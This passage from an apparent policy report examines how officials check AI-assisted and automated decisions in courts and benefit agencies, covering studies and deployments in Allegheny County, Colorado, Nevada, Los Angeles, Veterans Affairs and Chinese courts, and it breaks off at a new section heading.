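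The recalculated scores may also make the screeners look better than they were. The people listed in a case, and what the county knows about them, can change as the case develops. If an investigation added damaging information to the record, the recalculated score might rise, and the screener would seem to have caught an error that did not exist on the day of the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes probably affected the scores less than the database fault did.

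### What the screeners knew that the score lacked

Screeners knew what the caller had said, which the models did not use. They could also open the county's records themselves, which contained the right information even when a query had returned zero. An error in the score therefore did not affect the evidence screeners used to check it.

The county had also trained these screeners to make decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. The same question applies to an agency introducing error-flagging software, because its first users learned to find errors unaided and their replacements may not.

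The tool displayed a score without explaining it or showing the inputs behind it. Seeing the inputs might have helped screeners notice the false zeros, but it might also have led them to think they no longer needed to open the records. A program that summarizes medical evidence for a disability judge could have the same effect, and a judge who reads only the summary can't check it against the file for mistakes.

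The researchers identified these reasons from their analysis and discussions with county staff. They could not vary any of the reasons, so the study does not show how much each one mattered.

Independent information doesn't protect equally against every wrong recommendation. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research from Maryland on judges who received sentencing recommendations that people had miscalculated. The judges were more likely to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low for violent offenses, and tended to discount those that were mistakenly high.

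### Law students reviewing default judgments

A language model's advice can be easier to check than a score, because the model can quote the evidence for it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested a program of this kind with 66 law students. A court can enter a default judgment against someone who does not respond to a lawsuit. In Los Angeles, court attorneys review requests for these judgments in debt cases, spending an average of four minutes per request to check more than a dozen legal requirements. The court had rejected none of the 92 requests in a sample, although the researchers found six with defects that should have blocked the judgment.

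The program, called the Default Assistant, uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It extracts relevant quotes and tables from the filings and confirms that they appear there before recommending whether to mark a requirement "satisfied" or "not satisfied". The reader can click through to the original page.

After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to 10 minutes per case. The researchers randomly assigned students to work with or without the program, so that half of the reviews were done with its help. Students with the program were right about the requirements 5.3 percentage points more often and took 25.9 percent less time on each one.

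| What the defect should have led to | Reviews of defective cases | Found without the program | Found with the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection of the request | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| A smaller judgment | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| An amended filing | 44 | 38 | 39 |

Most of the improvement in finding defects came from catching requests for more money than the original complaint had sought. The program also reduced students' false alarms from 31 to 18 percent of the cases that needed no amendment.

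The Default Assistant was wrong on 2 to 13 percent of decisions, depending on the requirement. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of these mistakes, but sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a requirement that unassisted students had judged correctly. On the debtor's address, students with the program found 12 of 19 defects and students without it found 13, a difference too small to mean much. The researchers did not plant errors in the advice, so there were few wrong recommendations to study.

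Students working with the program were 1 to 3 points more accurate than the program alone on six of the seven requirements, and 2 points less accurate on the other. This advantage could have been due to chance. Letting students disagree with the program added little accuracy over adopting every recommendation in this test, where the requirements were mostly factual and the program outperformed unassisted students on all seven.

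Court staff might respond differently from the students. They have more experience but usually less than half the time, and the court does not normally use the explicit checklist that both groups had. The study also marked any requirement left unfinished after 10 minutes as satisfied. If slower students ran out of time, this rule would have lowered the number of defects found by those working without the program.

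Another large experiment gave a language model to sitting judges but measured different outcomes. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani law, and training on how to use it. The second received JudgeGPT but only a general course on technology and law. The third took the general course without access to JudgeGPT.

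Districts with more judges in the first group resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 percent, while appeals fell slightly. These figures don't measure how often judges followed a wrong answer, because errors that go unnoticed aren't appealed. But the specific training shifted judges away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers take more work to verify, and toward tasks such as improving text. A court can reduce its exposure to wrong advice by steering judges away from questions whose answers they can't easily check.

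### Judging before seeing the advice

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes encouraging users to consider the evidence for themselves as one of the two main approaches to reducing overreliance on a machine's advice. It gives cognitive forcing as an example, a term for designs that keep users from quickly accepting the machine's answer. For example, a program can withhold its advice until the user has recorded a decision.

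Two experiments support showing officials the AI's advice after they have made their own judgment. Participants, who weren't judges, made simulated judgments about criminal defendants. Incorrect AI advice reduced their accuracy more when it came before their own judgment than when it came afterwards.

Software that checks a finished draft follows the safer order in one respect. A Social Security judge, for example, has already settled the outcome and findings, so a flag can't influence the judge's first view. A decision writer who runs the program before reading the file closely loses this protection.

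Judging first could also make adjudicators too attached to their own answers. In the first hypothetical set of 1,000 drafts, the program raised 140 true flags and 80 false ones. Each percentage-point drop in the acceptance rate for true flags therefore leaves 1.4 more errors in place, while each point drop for false flags prevents only 0.8. Making adjudicators less receptive helps only if acceptance of false flags falls by more than 1.75 times as many points as acceptance of true ones. If acceptance fell from 80 to 65 percent for true flags and from 20 to 10 percent for false ones, the share of bad decisions would rise from 10.4 to 11.7 percent.

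A program can also use the person's first answer to decide whether to offer advice. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, people made more accurate predictions when the algorithm advised them only at selected times than when it advised them constantly. They also responded more to the advice they received. With constant advice, they often failed to recognize the cases where it would have helped most. An error-flagging program could likewise show only the flags most likely to improve the draft, though hiding the others would lead to more missed errors.

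### Time, feedback and the cost of disagreeing

Officials with little time may have to rely on advice that they would otherwise check. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, cites findings that people rely on algorithms when they must decide quickly, and that they rely on them too much in the cases where their own insight is more valuable. A disability judge has far longer than four minutes for a case, but may have little time to check flags that arrive just before signing.

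Officials get better at judging advice with experience only if they learn whether earlier advice was right. In the first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted how much they relied on a language model to match its accuracy over a small number of questions. But they learned the right answer promptly each time, and according to the study, such feedback may be rare in realistic settings. An adjudicator who wrongly dismisses a flag may not find out until a court remands the case, and one who wrongly accepts a flag may never find out. An agency could provide faster feedback by having experienced staff recheck a random sample of answered flags within a few days and send the results to the adjudicators who answered them.

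Disagreeing with a recommendation can also have personal consequences for an official. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models officials who are worse off whenever they depart from a recommendation, such as a judge who fears releasing a defendant against an algorithm's advice. They therefore follow the recommendation more often, even if it has not changed their view of the facts.

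A simplified version shows the effect on flags. Suppose an adjudicator thinks a flag has probability q of being right, and that wrongly accepting or wrongly dismissing it would do the same harm, counted as 1. Let k be the personal cost of dismissing it. The expected cost of accepting the flag is 1 − q, and the expected cost of dismissing it is q + k. The adjudicator therefore accepts when

q > (1 − k)/2

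If adjudicators face no personal penalty for rejecting a flag, they accept any flag that is more likely right than wrong. If that penalty, k, is 0.2, they accept any flag with more than a 40 percent chance of being right, including some they believe are probably wrong.

In Allegheny County, screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close a call with the mandatory label, which made it more work to disagree with the tool, yet they still closed a third of these calls. A rule that requires written reasons only for dismissing a flag would also make disagreeing more work than agreeing. An agency could remove the imbalance by requiring a short reason for accepting a flag as well, although the adjudicator would then have to write something about every flag.

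## When AI writes the draft and the official checks it

Programs like Insight look for mistakes in a draft that a person has written. Some agencies and courts have begun to reverse these roles, so that a program writes the draft from the case file and the adjudicator checks it for mistakes before signing. The adjudicator is free to change any word, but that freedom is only useful if they can find what needs changing.

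### Errors in the text and omissions

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, separates the mistakes in AI-written legal documents into two kinds. Some are in the text, such as an invented citation or a misquoted source, and a reader can check these against the record. Others are omissions, such as a controlling precedent or an important fact that the document never mentions. Nothing on the page points to an omission, so a reader can find it only by going back to the file and redoing the work that the software was meant to save. (This differs from the psychologists' "omission error", which is a lapse by the person checking.)

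Suppose a worker quit after a quarrel about shifts and after twice telling her manager about a faulty machine. If the draft decision gives the wrong resignation date, the official can catch it by opening her resignation letter. But a draft that describes the quarrel and omits the machine may be accurate in every sentence, and the official will notice the omission only if they remember the testimony or read the transcript.

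Insight can't detect evidence that a draft leaves out, but it checks drafts written by people who have normally read the file. When a program writes the draft, the official who signs it may be the first person to read the file, or may not read it at all.

Reviewing the output can catch some omissions, so Williams goes slightly too far in concluding that it cannot, even in principle, satisfy a duty to check for them. If the law requires every decision to list the evidence, a reader with a checklist can see that the list is missing. An official who conducted the hearing may also remember testimony that the draft leaves out. But neither the checklist nor the official's memory helps much when the draft omits a single page of a thousand-page medical file.

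### The Colorado trial

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in Colorado that tested the effect of having officials edit AI drafts instead of writing their own. The researchers worked with the US Department of Labor and the state agency that decides unemployment claims. An adjudicator there must find out why a claimant's job ended. If the worker and the employer give different accounts, the adjudicator sends follow-up questions to one or both, and the exchange can take weeks.

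The trial tested how those questions were drafted and did not test the drafting of final decisions. Omissions still matter at this stage, because a questionnaire that misses the key issue can lead to another round of questions or to a wrong decision.

The tool used two language models. The first read the claim and suggested topics to ask about, such as an accusation that the worker had fallen asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator chose among the topics and could add instructions. The second model then drafted questions, which the adjudicator could edit, delete or add to. The claims data had to stay on the state's own systems, so the researchers used small versions of Meta's Llama 3 and trained them on questionnaires written by some of the agency's most experienced adjudicators. A newer model might write better drafts.

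Eight adjudicators worked through 200 historical claims in which the worker had quit. The researchers assigned each claim to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without, and each adjudicator switched between using the tool and working without it from week to week. This produced 788 questionnaires. Six members of the agency's quality assurance team and senior management then made 1,598 pairwise comparisons of questionnaires for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them.

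Comparing questionnaires side by side is a good way to find omissions. If one asks about the faulty machine and the other doesn't, a reviewer can see the gap without searching the file. An agency could audit AI-written decisions the same way, by having someone independently write decisions for a sample of the same cases and comparing the two versions.

The tool saved an average of 4 seconds per questionnaire, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.8, where p is the probability of a difference at least that large if the tool had no effect). Reviewers didn't clearly prefer the questionnaires written with its help (p = 0.37). All eight adjudicators still rated the tool useful, and half believed it saved time.

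Their comments help explain the result. On simple claims, the tool quickly confirmed that little remained to be done. On complex ones, adjudicators spent as much time refocusing the draft on the important details as they had saved by not writing it. Assisted questionnaires were also slightly longer, averaging 4.3 questions instead of 3.8.

The reviewers also compared some of the models' unedited questionnaires with the ones the agency had originally sent. They preferred the AI version 54 percent of the time and the agency's 31 percent of the time, and rated the rest equal. With only 90 comparisons, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.1). It was still large enough to be puzzling, because the software seemed to do better than the agency's past work but had not improved the work of the people who used it.

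Magesh and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The adjudicators in the trial may have been more skilled than the average person who handled the original claims. They also worked without the pressure of a backlog, on a screen that gathered the relevant facts in one place. Or they may have taken more care because they knew they were in a study (a Hawthorne effect). The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, but all three are consistent with the finding that reviewers preferred the questionnaires the adjudicators wrote without AI to the historical ones, by 56 to 26 percent.

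An agency that compared the AI drafts only with its old files would therefore have credited the software with an improvement that people also made without it. The result also casts doubt on the researchers' conclusion that the software performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator working under ideal conditions, because reviewers who compared the two directly favored the adjudicators.

The trial gives some reassurance about automation bias. Adjudicators submitted the AI draft unchanged only 22 percent of the time and almost never discarded it, and reviewers preferred the edited versions to the originals (p < 0.001). But the researchers did not plant mistakes in the drafts, so they couldn't count how many the adjudicators missed. An adjudicator can improve the wording of every question in the draft without noticing that an important one is missing.

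The tool did help the two adjudicators who said it often led them to new topics. They asked 1.1 more questions on average with it, and reviewers strongly preferred their assisted questionnaires to their unassisted ones. Reviewers had strongly favored their colleagues' work over theirs without the tool, but that gap disappeared with it. Magesh and colleagues suggest that AI drafts may help less experienced staff most and make decisions more consistent. The evidence for this is thin because they grouped adjudicators by survey answers instead of years of experience, and this group had only two members. If they are right, the staff who gain most from an AI draft are also likely to be the least able to notice what it has left out.

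The trial had other limits. The agency chose the eight adjudicators partly for their interest and availability, so most of its staff might respond differently. The trial covered only people who had quit, not people who had been fired. And because the claims were old, nobody could observe whether better questions would have led to fewer rounds of follow-up, faster decisions or fewer appeals.

### Nevada's unemployment appeals

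Nevada plans to have software draft decisions in unemployment benefit appeals. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes the project as of March 2026, when the state's employment agency expected to start using the tool within weeks. When someone appeals a decision on benefits, an official called a referee holds a hearing and issues a written ruling within 30 days. Google runs the tool, which reviews the hearing information, including any documents, and checks the relevant state laws and regulations. According to Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the tool works from the hearing transcript and recommends whether to approve, deny or modify the claim.

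The tool also drafts the ruling, which the referee must sign before the agency can issue it. State officials emphasize that the referee makes the final decision and that two state employees are involved. A referee who held the hearing can find omissions more easily than one who sees only the draft and the file. But the tool proposes the outcome as well as the wording, so it does more than a Social Security decision writer, who works from a judge's instructions.

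The agency tested the tool on old appeals and found both kinds of mistake. It sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law, which a referee could look up. It also failed to gather information from all the documents in an appeal, which a referee could discover only by knowing what the documents contained. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said both problems had been fixed but that teaching the tool to make accurate rulings was taking much longer than expected.

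The contract requires the tool to produce decisions that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten, and the state wants a somewhat higher rate. This target does not measure how many of the remaining mistakes referees would catch. It also needs to be compared with the error rate of referees who wrote their own decisions. If that rate was 5 percent (an invented figure), referees would have to catch half of the tool's mistakes to do as well as before. A target based on the outcome could also count a ruling as correct when it reached the right result but left out evidence, and that ruling might be harder to defend in court.

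The Nevada Independent reports that the tool can produce a ruling in five minutes and that human review adds 10 to 30 minutes. Without the tool, a ruling takes from 10 minutes to several hours. A three-hour case could therefore take 15 to 35 minutes, but a 10-minute case would take longer than it does now. Nevada's employment agency, DETR, claimed in an award application, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), that the tool had cut decision times by up to 75 percent. The application gives no error rates, and the agency was still testing the tool the following March.

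Whether 10 to 30 minutes is enough depends on what the referee needs to find. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search. If it takes an average of κ minutes to find a particular mistake, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − exp(−V/κ)

Suppose a referee needs an average of 5 minutes to find an error in the text but 30 minutes to find an omission, which requires going through the transcript and exhibits. These invented averages illustrate how differently the same review can work for the two kinds of mistake.

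| Review time | Share of errors in the text missed | Share of omissions missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 14% | 72% |
| 30 minutes | less than 1% | 37% |

The table assumes that the referee spends the time searching the file. A referee who only rereads the draft will usually miss the omission no matter how long they take.

How long people search also depends on how often they expect to find something. Lijo tested this in a small experiment that used an AI reviewer instead of people. The reviewer was given AI-written business briefs, each with nine figures to check. When it knew how often the author made mistakes, it let no wrong figures through. When Lijo understated that rate tenfold, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of the briefs. People may respond less sharply, but an agency that tells staff its tool is highly accurate should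 expect some of them to check less.

Lijo also proposes weighing time saved against extra mistakes by dividing the minutes saved per case by the increase in the share of cases with an error. If Nevada's tool saved 35 minutes per appeal but led to three more wrong rulings in every hundred, the result would be about 1,170 minutes, or 19 hours, so the agency would save time overall only if dealing with a wrong ruling took less than that. The calculation leaves out the harm to a claimant who can't pay the rent while waiting for a correction.

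A claimant may also have trouble getting a ruling corrected. *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024), an article about the Nevada project, points out that a state district court can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's. The referee's review may therefore be the claimant's best chance of having someone notice that an AI draft overlooks evidence. But the article also reports scholars' concern that staff may feel pressure to approve AI decisions quickly.

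The pressure comes partly from the shortage of referees that led the agency to look for software, because the same referees must now check the drafts. The Nevada Independent reported that the agency had a backlog of more than 10,000 appeals when it planned the project in 2024. The backlog has since subsided. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), Carl Stanfield, the agency's chief information officer, said that the work requires very specialized people who know the law, and that the agency had only so many of them.

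In *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion article in The Nevada Independent, human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll argues that a referee who keeps rejecting the tool's drafts will look like a bottleneck instead of a careful employee. He offers no data on Nevada's referees, but the agency could test his prediction by recording how often each referee changes a draft's outcome and how long each review takes. A referee who almost never changes an outcome might be working with very good drafts or might not be checking them, so someone would also need to review a sample of those cases from the original file.

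### Tentative rulings in Los Angeles

Some civil judges in Los Angeles County are trying out an AI program called Learned Hand that drafts tentative rulings. A tentative ruling is the judge's provisional answer to a motion, which the lawyers can dispute before it becomes final.

The main objection is that a judge who begins with a finished ruling may never form a separate view of the motion. The draft already lays out which arguments matter and which side should win, and the judge may read the lawyers' papers looking for support for it. The experiments on simulated criminal cases support this concern: wrong AI advice did more damage when people saw it first.

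The independent review that the county promises before publishing AI-assisted orders answers part of this objection. A reviewer who checks the citations and compares the facts with the lawyers' papers should find most errors in the text. But if the reviewer also starts from the draft, its framing can influence both the judge and the reviewer. The review would be more independent if the judge read the papers and wrote down a provisional outcome before opening the draft, although this would take some of the time the program is supposed to save.

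In civil motions, unlike in many benefit cases, lawyers on both sides are well placed to catch what a tentative ruling omits. They know the record, and the losing side has a strong reason to point out an argument that the ruling ignored. This check works only if the judge is willing to change the ruling after hearing from them, and it works badly for someone without a lawyer. In an unopposed case, such as a request for a default judgment, nobody on the other side reads the draft.

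New York's courts are more cautious about the same kind of work. Williams describes an interim policy that treats general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal writing and research, because they may produce incorrect or invented citations. The court system's advisory committee says that a judge may delegate drafting to AI but may not delegate judgment to it.

That line is easy to apply when the judge has already decided the motion and tells the program what to write. The judge can then compare the draft with those instructions, and a missing reason stands out. When the program works directly from the lawyers' papers and proposes the outcome, it is much harder to tell which part of the work was only drafting. To keep drafting separate from deciding, a court could require the judge to enter the outcome and main reasons before the program produces any text.

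### Automated decisions at Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs has a system that writes and issues some decisions without any official checking the draft. It handles claims for a monthly benefit paid to the survivors of veterans whose deaths were connected to their military service. The software extracts data from scanned documents, such as the death certificate, and applies fixed rules, without using generative AI. If the claim meets the rules, the software grants it, authorizes the payment and sends the survivor a letter. Otherwise it passes the claim to an employee.

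The VA inspector general's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (April 2026) examined a sample of 160 grants. From the sample, it estimated that the software made about 8,100 such decisions in the year to August 2024, and that in at least 8,000 of them the decision or the letter broke legal requirements for documenting the evidence. Most listed only the death certificate, even when the software may have relied on other documents, such as proof that the claimant was the veteran's spouse.

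At least 7,000 of the letters also omitted the favorable findings, the points VA had accepted in the claimant's favor. Later adjudicators must accept these findings unless there is a clear and unmistakable error, so a survivor who doesn't know about them may be less able to defend the benefit or make another claim. The letters had a section for findings of fact, but it typically referred readers to a generic attachment on the legal criteria.

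Most of the survivors were entitled to the benefit. The auditors estimated that at least 2 percent of decisions led to improper payments, totaling at least $2.7 million. They deliberately took these cautious figures from the lower end of the statistical range. The central estimates were 418 decisions, or about 5 percent, and $6.7 million, but they are based on only nine cases in the sample.

The public radio station WFDD (2026) describes a wrong grant from the review. A veteran had a service-connected disability for hypertension, or high blood pressure, and the death certificate gave the cause of death as pulmonary hypertension, which is a different condition. The software treated the two as the same and granted the claim. A person who compared the certificate with the veteran's record could have caught the error, but only if they knew the difference.

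No adjudicator saw the decisions before the letters went out, so none had a chance to catch these problems. VA's Pension and Fiduciary Service was responsible, since it wrote the software's rules and later reviewed the quality of the software's decisions. The service had an early warning in April 2020, when an analyst reported that the automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. It closed the report that month without changing anything, reasoning that the decision and the letter together mentioned enough.

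Its quality reviewers had the next chance to catch the omissions. For decisions made by staff, their checklist covered the evidence summary and other legal requirements. For automated decisions, they used a separate checklist that covered whether the software had extracted the data correctly and followed its rules, and whether the claim should have been granted. A reviewer could answer every question correctly and still pass a letter that listed no favorable findings.

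About 88 percent of the letters were missing the same findings, so a reviewer with a better checklist who read two letters at random would have had almost a 99 percent chance of seeing the gap. Mistakes by human writers vary from one decision to the next, so finding them takes much larger samples. Having someone sign every letter would have added little if the signers had used the original checklist. One correction to the software would have fixed the gap in every later letter.

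The Veterans Benefits Administration, which runs the program, replied that its automated decisions comply with all legal requirements and that the law sets no minimum number of favorable findings. It also argued that staff checklists are meant to catch variation between people, which a rule-based system doesn't have. That explains why the two checklists might differ, but a system without variation will also repeat a legal mistake in every case. The administration agreed to revise the checklist and planned to add favorable findings to its letters by the end of October 2026. When the auditors looked at 20 more decisions from September and October 2025, they found similar errors.

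The review also raised the question of whether Congress knew that no person was involved. A 2022 law required VA to explain how its modernization plan would reflect several principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end" and that staff should continue to make decisions to grant benefits. VA's lawyers read these principles as aspirations, not binding rules. The plan VA sent to Congress did not disclose that software granted some death benefits on its own.

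VA treats disability claims by living veterans differently. FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports that a VA technology official told a congressional hearing in July 2026 that a trained employee decides every one of them. That would give the employee a chance to notice a mismatch such as pulmonary hypertension. Whether they do will depend on whether they open the medical evidence or work from what the software has extracted from it.

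## Chinese courts' alerts for judgments that depart from similar cases

Some Chinese courts have built software that compares a judge's draft with earlier judgments in similar cases and raises an alert if the result is too far from the usual one. Insight, by contrast, compares a draft with fixed rules and with facts from the case record. The Chinese software uses departure from past practice as a proxy for error, although a departure may be justified when the case is unusual.

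Chinese courts call the goal "like judgments in like cases". China Justice Observer explains this as consistency between the case a judge is deciding and cases that the same court or a higher one has concluded. *中国法院信息化发展报告* (2017), a report on technology in the Chinese courts, gives a practical reason for using software: a judge can know only a limited number of cases.

### How the software finds an unusual sentence

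Such a program first extracts details from past judgments, such as the offense, the amount stolen and whether the defendant confessed. It then retrieves cases that share those details, or uses a statistical model to predict the sentence. If 95 percent of comparable thefts led to sentences of 8 to 14 months, a draft that imposes 20 months would trigger an alert, but one that imposes 13 would not.

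If judges go on sentencing as before, about 50 of every 1,000 drafts will fall outside a range like this and trigger alerts, even if all 1,000 are correct. The program will also miss errors that leave the sentence inside the range, such as when a judge counts a stolen phone twice and imposes 13 months instead of 9.

*人工智能辅助法官决策研究* (Research on AI-Assisted Judicial Decision-Making) tested a way to flag judgments that depart from similar cases, using 460,486 records from China's public judgments website. The researchers trained a neural network to predict sentences and measured how far the actual sentences were from the predictions. Legal experts then examined two of the flagged judgments, which is far too few to estimate the share of flags that are correct.

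### The Supreme People's Court's rules

The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, has encouraged these tools through a series of policy documents. According to China Justice Observer, one document requires judges to search for similar and related cases before deciding. A 2018 document quoted in Fan's *被敞视的法官* (Judges Under Constant View, 2024) calls for intelligent warnings when a trial's process or result deviates from the norm.

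The Supreme People's Court's 2020 opinion on searching for similar cases limits the search to its own judgments and those of courts in the same province. Jiang and Sun (2024), in *司法正义的区差规律* (Regional Differences in Judicial Justice), read this limit as an admission that outcomes differ between regions. If an alert program follows this limit, the same sentence could trigger an alert in one province but not in another.

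In December 2022 the court issued an opinion that limits AI to an assisting role and keeps the judge responsible for the decision. Formally, then, an alert can't bind the judge. These are court policies, not statutes, and the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China AI Justice Atlas* lists no dedicated legislation on AI in criminal proceedings.

### Who receives the alert

Published sources give much less detail on what happens after an alert. In Jiangsu province, the high court and Southeast University's law school developed an early-warning system for similar cases with different outcomes. Southeast University's *The Achievements of Big Data Base in Law School have been Voted* (2018) announces an award for the system and reports that many local courts in the province were using it. The announcement gives no accuracy rate or number of alerts, and does not explain what a judge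 had to do after receiving one. Six months later, The Diplomat (2019) still described such warnings as something some courts had tried to develop.

National figures mostly concern search tools. Fan reports that by the end of 2021, software could automatically suggest similar cases in 3,256 courts and help write a report on the search in 3,191. Neither figure measures how many courts compared drafts with past judgments. Chen reports in *China’s court AI reaches every corner of justice system* that the Supreme People's Court claimed in 2022 that AI had a role in every verdict, but that could be true even if the AI only suggested cases.

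The Yibin Intermediate People's Court in Sichuan province has a related platform whose procedure is much better documented. Papagianneas (2023), in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice*, reconstructs the procedure from the court's report and rules. The software looks for group disputes that may affect social stability, difficult cases with a significant effect on society, cases that may conflict with an earlier decision of the same or a higher court, and cases where someone has accused the judge of misconduct.

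Possible conflict with an earlier decision comes closest to a deviation alert. But the platform screens cases after the court registers them, so it can flag one before the judge has written anything. A flag then goes through these steps:

1. The platform sends the flag to a court leader, meaning the president, a vice-president or the head of a division.
2. The leader must review the case and either start supervision or decline. The platform records the choice and the reasons for it, and also records a failure to respond.
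3. A leader who starts supervision chooses from a list of measures, such as reading the file, attending the hearing or asking the judge to report on the case.
4. A leader who disagrees with the judge's ruling can't change it directly. The leader must refer the case to a meeting of professional judges, which gives non-binding advice, or to the adjudication committee, a higher decision-making body within the court.
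5. The platform keeps a permanent record of the supervision and its results.

In Yibin, the leader must therefore respond to the flag first. This follows from a reform that began in 2015, which ended leaders' power to approve judgments before they became valid and made judges accountable for life for the quality of their cases. Many leaders then worried that any supervision would look like unlawful interference, and the platform gives them an approved way to step in.

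The record of court leaders' interventions may not capture all of them. Papagianneas cites research in which leaders avoided registering their interventions and had enough influence over judges' careers to discourage judges from registering them. The rules have also moved back toward supervision. A national opinion from 2021 lets a leader ask the judge to reconsider a judgment in a sensitive case. Since 2023, the courts have promoted a system in which leaders read and review judges' work, according to Fan's *院庭长审判监管权的机制与动因* (How and Why Court Leaders Supervise Trials, 2025).

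### Explaining a departure to a superior

*Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026) describes platforms that warn judges when a draft diverges from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines. Some also propose a correction. A judge who wants to keep the original draft must first justify the departure to the court's leadership.

Under this comply-or-explain rule, Chinese judges who don't comply must explain their decisions to people with power over their careers. When a Social Security judge explains a mismatch with the vocational expert's testimony, the explanation goes to a decision writer, who has no such power. Chinese judges therefore have a stronger reason to comply, even when the alert is wrong.

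According to Fan, evaluation results affect Chinese judges' rank, bonuses and honors, and the evaluations rely heavily on measurable indicators. Fan argues that a judge who wants to do well under this system should limit their discretion and follow the formal standard, which saves time and avoids potential liability.

In the earlier model, a judge who faces a personal burden (*k*) of 0.6 for dismissing an alert would accept any alert with more than a 20 percent chance of being right.

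Luo draws on fieldwork and court documents but does not count the courts that require such explanations or the drafts that judges changed. Papagianneas leaves open how the Jiangxi and Yibin platforms affect judges' behavior. The incentives make conformity a reasonable prediction, and Luo's fieldwork supports it, but none of these studies measures how much judges conform.

### Consistency and corruption

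Which judge hears a case seems to affect the sentence. Wu (2021), in *量刑自由裁量权的边界* (The Limits of Sentencing Discretion), studied nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments on theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and causing traffic accidents. The judge's identity explained 5 to 11 percent of the differences in sentences. If that is a share of the variance, and sentences for an offense have a standard deviation of 10 months, the differences between judges have a standard deviation of about 2 to 3 months, which is substantial given that it depends on which judge a defendant happens to get.

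But most judges stayed close to the collective average. Only a few departed from it significantly, and some of those did so for several offenses. Wu proposes respecting the discretion of the majority and concentrating on the outliers. This supports monitoring patterns across many cases more than it supports flagging single drafts. One unusually long sentence may reflect an unusually serious theft, but a judge who is harsh across 50 thefts and 30 frauds is harder to explain that way. (The EU's AI Act has a clause on software that detects deviations from earlier decisions.)

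Shanghai's courts look for signs of corruption in patterns across cases. Jia (2024), president of the Shanghai High People's Court, reports in *论数字法院* (On Digital Courts) that a few legal representatives there had far more clients with suspended sentences than normal. The system now monitors these representatives and sends warnings about their cases to court leaders, who must review them within a set period. Jia doesn't report how many warnings led to proof of corruption.

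Chance alone would produce some of these patterns. Suppose 30 percent of comparable defendants receive suspended sentences. A lawyer with 12 clients has about a 1 in 5,000 chance that 10 or more will receive one, so among 10,000 such lawyers, about two would reach that number by luck. Other lawyers with such records might specialize in minor cases or be good at their jobs. The warning is a reason to examine the files, but a judge who refused the next suspended sentence only to avoid suspicion would be punishing the defendant for the lawyer's record.

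Jia also gives the most detailed figures on how widely a Chinese court system uses alerts. By June 2024, Shanghai's courts had built 1,390 models and embedded more than 320 in their case-handling systems. Many, like Insight's checks, look for wrong legal citations, missed procedural steps or two awards for the same loss. Others show judges how courts have handled typical cases, such as dangerous driving. Judges now check alerts and report back as part of their daily work.

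These numbers show that Shanghai's system is large, but not how accurate it is. One program identified 923 suspected cases in which people had faked car sales to obtain money from auctions of Shanghai license plates. Jia says the courts dealt with the cases according to law, but doesn't say how many of the suspicions proved correct.

### When past cases are a poor standard

Past judgments may repeat the same mistake. Suppose courts in a province have misread a sentencing rule for years and imposed sentences that are too long. The system will alert a judge who reads the rule correctly, but not colleagues who repeat the mistake. Requiring that judge to follow the earlier cases would make the courts more consistent but less accurate.

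Conformity can also narrow the standard over time. Suppose judges leave a safety margin by using only the middle 90 percent of the permitted range, and the court recalculates the range from their sentences each year. A range six months wide would shrink to about three and a half months after five years. The program would then flag differences it once accepted, even if the cases were as varied as before.

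Software also cannot avoid the legal question of which cases are alike. Two defendants may each steal the same amount, one from a supermarket and the other from a patient who needed the money for surgery. A program that matches only the offense and the amount will treat the cases as similar. Someone has to decide whether the victim's situation should count, and Luo reports that internal court authorities often define what a "similar case" is. Zhou (2020) argues in *刑事案件“同案同判”的理性审视* (A Rational Examination of "Like Judgments in Like Cases" in Criminal Law) that no two cases are identical, and distinguishes unjustified differences in punishment from those that keep it proportionate and better suited to the individual case.

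An alert would be easier to answer if it came with the matched cases and the details used to match them. The judge could then point out, for example, that the comparison left out the victim's surgery. With only a warning that a sentence is 40 percent too high, the judge has to guess which details are missing.

Stern, Liebman and colleagues (2021), in *Automating Fairness?*, also found that the data in Chinese court systems are incomplete and the algorithms often untested. They warn that algorithmic analysis could diminish judges' authority. Outsiders have since lost much of their ability to check the data. Pekingnology's *Tsinghua law professors call for renewing open access to China's court judgments* describes a sharp fall in the number of judgments on the public website and a leaked instruction for courts to upload all their judgments to an internal database. That database may give the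 courts a better basis for comparison, but a defense lawyer can't use it to show that an alert was wrong.

### Drafts generated from past cases

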